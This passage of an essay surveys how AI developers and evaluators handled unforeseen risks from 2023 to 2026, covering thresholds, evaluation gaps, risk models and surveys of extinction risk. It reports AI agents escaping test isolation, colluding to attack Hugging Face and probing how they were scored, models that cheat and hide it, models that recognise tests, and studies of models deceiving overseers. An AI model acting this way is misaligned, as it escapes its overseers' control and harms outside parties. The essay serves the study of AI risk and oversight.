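A government could therefore reasonably refuse the plan, even though it looks good on every outcome the government can list. With these figures, refusing is right if the unlisted outcomes are worse than −180 on average.

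It is much harder to say where the −300 comes from. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that a policy-maker might judge from past technologies, whose unforeseen effects were often bad. But some of those effects were good, and people remember the bad ones better. One of their examples is the first computer networks of the late 1960s, when few people imagined that anyone would carry most of human knowledge in a pocket. Letting the planet warm also has unlisted outcomes, so doing nothing needs a "??" column too, and only the difference between the two columns matters. Hansson's test of asymmetry is a way to check whether there is any reason to expect a difference.

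They also propose a rule that needs fewer invented numbers. If people expect to become more aware and otherwise no less rational or informed, the probability they give an event today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it then. Say a ticket pays $1 if it is sunny. A woman values it at 50 cents now, but is certain that she will value it at 30 cents once she has thought of more kinds of weather. A bookmaker can sell her the ticket now for 50 cents and buy it back later for 30, so she will lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

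The rule allows more change than reverse Bayesianism does. Someone who gives sun and cloud a probability of 0.4 each may think it equally likely that she will later give them 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6. The average for each is still 0.4, although she knows that the ratio between them will change.

If every round of research has raised an estimate of risk, and assessors expect the next to raise it again, they should therefore raise it now. This rule would not have helped with the early forecasts of ozone loss, which rose and then fell, so there was no clear direction in which to correct them.

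Expecting to learn of new possibilities is also a reason not to make commitments too early. Steele and Stefánsson think there is something irrational about paying to stop one's later, more aware self from changing course. *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay on an internet forum, applies this idea to advanced AI systems that might bind themselves to a strategy before bargaining with others. Such a system might commit itself without having considered that the other side could have a different idea of fairness, and be unable to take the commitment back once it does. But committing early can be an advantage in bargaining, because the other side then has to adapt. A system can't wait until it has thought of everything, so it would have to decide how much more thinking is worth the delay without knowing what it might think of.

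## How AI developers and evaluators handle what they do not know, 2023 to 2026

AI developers also have to act before they have thought of everything. Engineers design a reactor part by part, but developers create a large model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text and completes tasks well. They then test the model to find out what it can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to missing knowledge. There is no blueprint for predicting how a model will behave, and little history to learn from.

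### Capability thresholds

The leading developers have settled on roughly the same procedure. They name abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each ability they set a capability threshold, the level at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. They test each new model, and if it reaches the threshold they train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and guard it more closely against theft. Sixteen developers signed commitments along these lines at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

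OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and promised work on finding new kinds of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns". The second version, published in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what to do, senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results, a position similar to that of the Atomic Energy Commission when it both promoted and regulated reactors.

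Thresholds replace the open question of what could go wrong with the testable question of whether a model has a particular ability. This makes risk assessment manageable, but the tests cover only the abilities that have been listed.

### "Cannot rule out"

The procedure works best if tests show clearly which side of the threshold a model is on, but by 2025 they often did not. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. The model had done so much better than its predecessor on the key tests that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for them. Its policy required the safeguards for any model not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic said it might remove them if later tests showed that the model was less capable than feared.

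OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but OpenAI treated it as High anyway. Each recent model had been only slightly better than the one before, and OpenAI reasoned that enough small steps would eventually cross the threshold. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who could not say for sure that the model was dangerous, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without safeguards like those OpenAI put in place. OpenAI explained its decision about GPT-5 in nearly the same words when it released that model the following month.

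In 2026 the same doubt arose at the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level in cybersecurity. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI answered the question in less than a month because it could run the tests on computers. Testing whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory takes people, equipment and much more time.

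The phrase "cannot rule out", like the Wingspread statement on precaution, shifts the burden of proof to whoever claims the product is safe. A false alarm is less harmful here than under a ban, though, because the model only refuses some legitimate requests until the company relaxes the safeguards. In *Risky Business*, NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's 2025 decision as good practice for other developers.

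The phrase is weak because it leaves unclear how much doubt is enough. Neither company gave a probability in these announcements, so a reader can't tell a 1% suspicion from a 40% one. A company under commercial pressure could rule something out on evidence that it would have found insufficient a year earlier.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with each model, often assess risk by comparing models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It concludes that Opus 4.8 does not go beyond the capabilities of the company's most capable model. The July card for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. The September card describes one model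 released in two forms. The form for general use, Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Comparing a new model with an older one makes sense if the assessment of the older model was right. If Anthropic missed something about Fable 5, it may have missed the same thing about Opus 5. A model can also be less capable overall but better at one dangerous task. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had been right to release an earlier model in the series, but that the company's assessment process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

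### What a test leaves open

A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way, given it too little time or left out a useful tool. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent calls its results "a lower bound" for this reason. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing the agent, the agent apparently changed and began to answer after one short step instead of a long series of searches and calculations. Its scores on those questions fell below those of an older model. If SecureBio had tested only during that period, it might have concluded that the new model was weaker.

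Rare successes are easy to miss. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1 attempt out of 100. Testers who make 20 attempts will see nothing but failures 82% of the time:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A user who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can reduce this problem by making more attempts themselves, but somebody has to check each result, and in biology the only convincing check may be an experiment that nobody should do.

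Scores can also be too high. A model may find the answers to a test online or may have seen the questions during training. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. A perfect score also does not show how much harder a task the model could have done.

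METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into that difficulty when measuring "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the true figure might have been 17 hours or 100. METR needed longer tasks, which take longer to write and to try out on people.

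Models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI has written about this problem, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (РБК-Украина). Fixed tests cover only known problems, and a model can learn to recognise the tests and adjust its answers to get a better score. OpenAI also found that the models that paid most attention to how they might be judged followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Test results can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI wants to supplement fixed tests with observations of real use and with other AI agents that search for bad behaviour. What those agents find depends on their access and resources, and it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in practice.

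### A trial with novices

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the biological worry more directly. They asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out a series of virology tasks, and randomly assigned them to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. About 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with about 5 in the internet group (6.6%).

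Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could have missed a large effect, and it does not prove that AI doesn't help. If AI had doubled the chance of success, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had at best about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI moderately reducing the success rate, having no effect, or raising the rate to more than two and a half times what it was without AI.

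The trial is evidence against the more alarming possibility that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about the people who worried OpenAI's advisers, seven experts who each spent a few hours with ChatGPT agent in 2025. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that it still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. They saw the real threat as a resourceful novice who kept going, and a trial of average novices over a limited period is unlikely to include one.

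Hansen and Tickner required high confidence that a risk did not exist before they classed a precaution as a false alarm. By that standard, the precaution of July 2025 would be an unsettled case. The trial also could not settle the question for the models of 2026, which were considerably more capable.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the difference between test results and real effects the "evaluation gap". In biology, for example, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the average human score of 40% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. Yet in the trial, novices with AI were not significantly better at completing the work than novices without it. Answering a question about a failed experiment is a different skill from noticing at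 the bench that something has gone wrong.

The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but with less time to learn. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results of their summer 2025 trial, companies had already released better models. A regulator who required such a trial before every decision would always be deciding about an old model.

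When a company "cannot rule out" a danger, it can act on weak evidence by adopting safeguards, because it can remove them later. Asilomar's organisers took the same approach when they began with strict containment and expected to relax it. This only works if someone continues the research. Otherwise, a company may keep a provisional safeguard for years without knowing whether it is needed, or drop it because it has become inconvenient.

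### Estimating the risk itself

Even an accurate test measures a model's abilities rather than its risk. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published attempts to estimate AI risk only measure abilities. They want analysts to set out the steps from an ability to actual harm, then estimate the probability of each step and the size of the loss.

Suppose 20 criminal gangs a year try to break into hospital computers. Each succeeds 5% of the time, and a success costs $50 million. Then

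expected loss = 20 × 0.05 × $50 million = $50 million a year

If an AI model raises the gangs' success rate from 5% to 10%, the expected loss doubles to $100 million. If the model also makes the crime so easy that the number of gangs attempting it doubles to 40, the loss rises to $200 million. A test of the model's hacking skill may help estimate the success rate, but not how many gangs will try or how hospitals will respond.

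Analysts usually have to ask experts for the missing numbers. They may then connect the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. This lets analysts avoid treating the steps as independent and update the network when a new test or incident provides evidence. But analysts need a probability for each combination of causes, and experts struggle to give good estimates even for simpler questions.

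*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces these methods back to the Reactor Safety Study and explains why they fit AI badly. Fault trees rely on engineers being able to identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and it can fail in ways that make a wrong answer look right, so the completeness problem is more severe than it was for reactors. In one adaptation, assessors work systematically through a model's abilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how harm could come about, working forwards from the model and backwards from the harm, and report a range instead of a single figure. This should produce a better list of risks, but assessors still have no way to show that it is complete.

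Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts that produced a long list of open questions: how much of the range of possible harms a risk model should cover, how analysts should combine test scores with expert opinion, how anyone can check the result when the disaster has never happened, and who should build the models and keep them up to date. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers already asks for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what the state of the art is.

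*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify outcomes that nobody has yet imagined and estimate their risk. It borrows from American terrorism insurance, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed imaginary attack on Atlanta. One team would write realistic stories of AI disasters, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. The paper sorts events into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. Repeating the exercise would move events from the first category to the second.

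Their model is a standard one in insurance. If *N* disasters happen in a given period and the losses are *Z₁*, *Z₂* and so on, then

total loss = *Z₁* + *Z₂* + … + *Z_N*

An analyst who uses only past events might find ten AI incidents a year costing $20 million each, for a yearly loss of $200 million. Suppose the writers then describe a failure of the banking system, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 200 chance per year and a cost of $100 billion. That adds $500 million to the expected yearly loss, so the estimate from past events alone was far too low. Writing out a vague fear in detail can also lower an estimate, because an underwriter who has to believe every step may find the fear less plausible.

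The underwriters would have a difficult job. An attack on one street in Atlanta is very unlikely, but it represents similar attacks on thousands of other streets, and someone has to decide how many. The underwriters would also have almost no record to check their estimates against, a problem that worried the Lewis reviewers about reactor vessels. The method seems more promising for adding to the list than for estimating probabilities.

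### Risks that drop off the list

Companies' frameworks sometimes omit risks that are already well known. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, compared the documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; models acting autonomously; and persuasion, meaning models that change people's beliefs. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from its framework, which now covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI decided to handle persuasion through its rules for users instead.

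In May 2026 much of the same risk returned under the name "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with new laws in California and Europe. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Maynard sees little sign that manipulation had suddenly become more likely, but regulators had begun to influence which risks OpenAI listed.

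Maynard identifies four filters that decide which risks stay in a company's framework: whether the company can measure them, how severe they are, whether someone can audit them, and how much managing them would disadvantage the company against competitors. A biological weapon passes the first three more easily than a gradual loss of trust in elections does. Maynard's comparison shows which risks the companies left out, but not why. OpenAI's explanation, that a framework for sudden disasters is the wrong place for persuasion, is reasonable. But a risk outside the framework is left to the company's discretion, without the published thresholds and promised responses that risks in the framework have.

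This is closer to Hess's undone science than to ignorance. People had identified and recorded the risk, but it was still dropped from the system meant to address it.

### The unauthorised actions of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating a computer, could attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to stay inside an isolated environment, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had asked them to do this. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be separate had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

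Other cases came to light in the following months. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had behaved unexpectedly, and their targets included government websites in the United States and Australia.

OpenAI had foreseen the general kind of harm. Cyberattacks and autonomous models had been on its list since 2023, so this was not ignorance in the strict sense. The surprise was more about when and where the harm happened, since the Preparedness Framework was better suited to a criminal using a finished product. Its general rule required safeguards before release for High models, and during development only for Critical ones. OpenAI designated its first Critical model, Astra, in September, and Astra had not taken part in the attack. The harm therefore came during a test meant to measure danger, from models that this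 rule did not cover during development.

The agents' cooperation is harder to classify. Researchers had long discussed cooperation among agents, but the isolation used in this test would have been a poor choice if anyone had expected hundreds of agents to work together against it. Rasmussen's team had similarly listed operator error without foreseeing what the operators did at Three Mile Island.

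OpenAI also reported that, judging from later tests, the safeguards its public products had in July would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to its own research, which would make the failure less excusable than an unforeseeable one, but easier to fix.

Whether anyone gave a warning is still disputed. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company had put growth before safety. If some of those incidents happened before July and staff reported them, the case would resemble Three Mile Island, where earlier warnings went unheeded.

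OpenAI used the July incident to design a new test, which gave models very hard tasks and left security systems within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get at them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it could also mean that Astra recognised the bait.

### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the July attack and held back a larger run until 28 August. It cited the attack and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz quotes this remark and OpenAI's admission that it needed an approach extending beyond the Preparedness Framework.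 Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company was also moving resources towards safety.

On 20 September a similar but smaller incident occurred. An error in the settings gave a model in training limited access to the internet, and it contacted an outside chatbot. This time another model assigned to monitor the training detected the problem. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Escape from isolation was already a known danger, and the company had spent the summer strengthening its barriers, but they still had a gap that nobody had found. In November OpenAI concluded that isolation alone is not enough for very capable models, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. OpenAI's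 *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, use inside the company and public release.

OpenAI is also adopting safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other dangerous industries have used them for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sketches how a safety case might cover two hazards of advanced AI: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability may bring behaviour that nobody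 has seen.

Six weeks later OpenAI already required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. These safety cases are presumably much simpler than those an aircraft maker writes. The same announcement introduced a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order and blocks all output if the system fails. This protects against some unlisted dangers, because a model can be stopped even if nobody predicted what it would do, but a person or monitoring program still has to notice that something is wrong.

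Ord and colleagues' objection that the argument itself may be mistaken also applies to a safety case. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case doesn't aim to list all the ways harm could arise, so it can't replace a risk model. Outsiders may find what the writers of a safety case missed. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models from inside the company. Apollo will send six people for four months. They will check, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for subverting their developers' aims and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

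The terms affect what the public will learn. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

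At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. He also proposed that the law require companies to assess risks before each training run, not only before release. This would cover the stage when the 2026 accidents happened.

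Hours later OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The industry would raise these limits as safety methods improved. To pass the first limit, a company would have to show that people can still monitor what its model is doing. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. If a model gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4.

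A limit on general ability has an advantage over thresholds for biology or hacking because nobody has to name the danger first. The European Environment Agency's use of persistence as a warning sign for chemicals has the same advantage. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports serious problems with perplexity, the measure used for the limit. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures, and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as reasoning step by step. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity, and the model would remain under the limit.

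## The dispute over probabilities and historical comparisons for AI risk

A limit on general ability lets regulators act without naming a danger, but they still have to decide how strict to make it. Many people think that requires knowing how likely a catastrophe is, and in September 2026 several people in the industry offered figures. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered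 absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology.

These estimates are hard to compare because Hubinger's covers ten years, Irving's has no time frame, and Williams's depends on what governments do. These people were also not chosen to represent their field.

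### What the surveys found

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the third round, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5%, but the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

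In the survey's fourth round, the median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The doubling probably overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers and only 51% of researchers, across three versions of the question, said 10% or more. If two or three in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

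Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied. Roughly 760 of those who replied gave a probability of 10% or more. They make up 4% of everyone invited, and nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. AI Impacts believes that the sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at these conferences. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026.

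Wording matters too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 round object that its framing promotes the idea of AI as a threat to human existence. The survey's lead author replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have misunderstood the method and underestimated how robust it is. But the fourth round shows how much wording can change the answers. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. If two similar questions produce answers 56 years apart, a difference of a few percentage points in the estimated chance of extinction can't mean much.

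The Forecasting Research Institute puts narrower questions to a standing panel of AI experts and to superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

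| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' worry therefore depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. Anyone who wants a single figure must first estimate how likely each scenario is. The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the general public gave 35%.

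A third group gave far more alarming estimates. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Even assuming cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

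If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The forecasting panel's medians imply only about a 15% chance of its smaller disaster by 2031. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because many of the 18 risks overlap, so one event could count under several headings, and the Delphi experts also counted severe damage to democracy or privacy. Still, of the two panels, only the Delphi experts would lead a government to think a catastrophe within five years quite likely.

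For the most recent poll, in early October 2026, the trade publication Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible.

Kauk put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published opinion. If people ask a chatbot how dangerous AI is and repeat its answer in the next survey, answers could become more uniform even if no one has learned more about the risk.

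### Is a rough number better than none?

People who don't give a probability usually describe the risk with a phrase. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, spoke in September of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control very soon. One official might take that to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 4. Both could agree with Christiano and not notice that they disagreed with each other until they had to decide what to do.

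People can also use numbers to find out whether their disagreement matters. Suppose that delaying a model costs the public $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,000. Two people who put that chance at 1% and 20% could both favour the delay. Someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 could not, because the delay could reduce the chance by at most 1 in 10,000.

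Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can get a probability from the frequency of similar past events, as an insurer does, or from a tested model, as an astronomer does with an asteroid. Neither is available for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs a better reason than that to restrict what people may do. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, similarly argues that some AI technologies pose uncertainties that nobody can calculate.

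This is Knight's complaint about "three chances in four", and it applies well to the September figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but in the same answer he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks. Hinton may have been expressing strong concern as a number. If so, the number looks like a measurement in a newspaper but adds no information beyond that concern.

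The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government makes a judgement about the danger whether or not it writes one down. If it lets a company train a more powerful model, it is treating the danger as small enough to accept. Governments also rely on judgement when they decide whether to go to war. The policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates may be those that impose little burden. A long pause in training makes sense only if the danger is fairly high, so anyone considering one has to estimate the danger.

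Doing well on other questions would give forecasters some credibility on extinction risk, but only a limited amount. A good record on next year's test scores does not show that someone can tell a 1% chance of disaster from a 0.01% chance. Extinction is a single event, and nobody would be alive to score the forecast if it happened. Even with 200 independent questions on which a forecaster had said 1%, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no disaster if the forecaster were exactly right.

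### Calculating the Compton constant

Max Tegmark, one of the two people who corrected the collider arguments in 2005, wants AI developers to calculate the chance of losing control of a very capable system. He calls this probability the Compton constant. The name is slightly unfortunate because Bethe suspected Compton of making up his estimate of three in a million.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Tegmark and three colleagues, describes a way to begin estimating the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI. The researchers had AI models play games in which one model tries to deceive or defeat another that is overseeing it, for example by hiding a flaw in a computer program. They estimated how the overseer's success falls as the other model becomes more capable. They also considered chains of oversight, in which each model supervises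 a slightly stronger one. When the strongest system was far ahead of the first overseer, by a margin that would win about ten games in eleven at chess, oversight succeeded at best about 52% of the time. Tegmark puts the Compton constant above 90% if companies race to build such systems.

A published calculation would let other people check each assumption, which they can't do with a hunch. Tegmark also hopes that governments would find it easier to agree on common rules if several companies arrived at similar figures.

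But to get from the chance of losing a game to the chance of losing control of the world, a developer would have to estimate how often a model would try to escape, whether other safeguards would stop it, and what it could do afterwards. Other attempts at AI risk modelling lack the same numbers. The company would also be assessing the safety of its own product. General Electric's estimate of one in 400 trillion and the NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 show that people who want a machine to be safe can underestimate its risk.

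The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of total risk was doubtful, but engineers learned from the study which weaknesses to fix. A better defence of the Compton constant is that it could be useful in the same way, if outsiders calculated it and reported which safeguard contributed most. Publishing it as a single percentage on a company's website would probably do more harm than good.

### Examining the pathways

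In November 2026 Breakthrough Journal published an essay by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, who want people to spend less time on the probability of doom and more on how a catastrophe would happen. They claim no expertise in AI, but argue from their experience with climate change and nuclear power that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the remedies are often less sweeping than either side expects.

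They apply this to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. During training, undetected cheating had earned rewards, so the models learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a badly secured environment, with the safeguards of its commercial products switched off. This explanation doesn't require the agents to have had wishes of their own, and each step suggests a fix.

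The two writers also discuss a 2025 RAND study of ways AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there aren't enough working warheads to kill everyone. It considered extinction through climate change plausible because an AI might secretly make huge amounts of powerful greenhouse gases. The writers find it odd to assume that an AI could secretly take over that much industry but couldn't build more warheads. They also argue that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, because a war that killed a billion people would be unthinkable even if others survived.

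Others share their demand for detail. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that it must be possible to disprove scientific claims. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, says that making a virus requires the right steps in the right order and under the right conditions, and that an attempt would probably fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers that a sufficiently intelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Researchers could test part of this disagreement, for example by measuring how often models persuade people to break a laboratory's rules.

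The weakness of this approach is the completeness problem. The tests of CFCs in 1930 were also concrete, but they did not reveal the damage to the ozone layer. An AI more capable than its assessors might likewise find a pathway they had not thought of, which is what worries people like Larsen. The two writers could reply that an unfamiliar plan still needs familiar things, such as money, computers and a laboratory, and that guarding those would hinder many plans at once. That seems right but limited, and it means their approach works best when assessors treat the list of pathways as incomplete.

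Their argument is weaker when they say that every prominent incident involved models in environments designed to test their limits. The smaller incident of 20 September happened in an ordinary training run, after a configuration error. And Hugging Face was a real company, whatever the agents' environment was designed for.

### Three ways of using history

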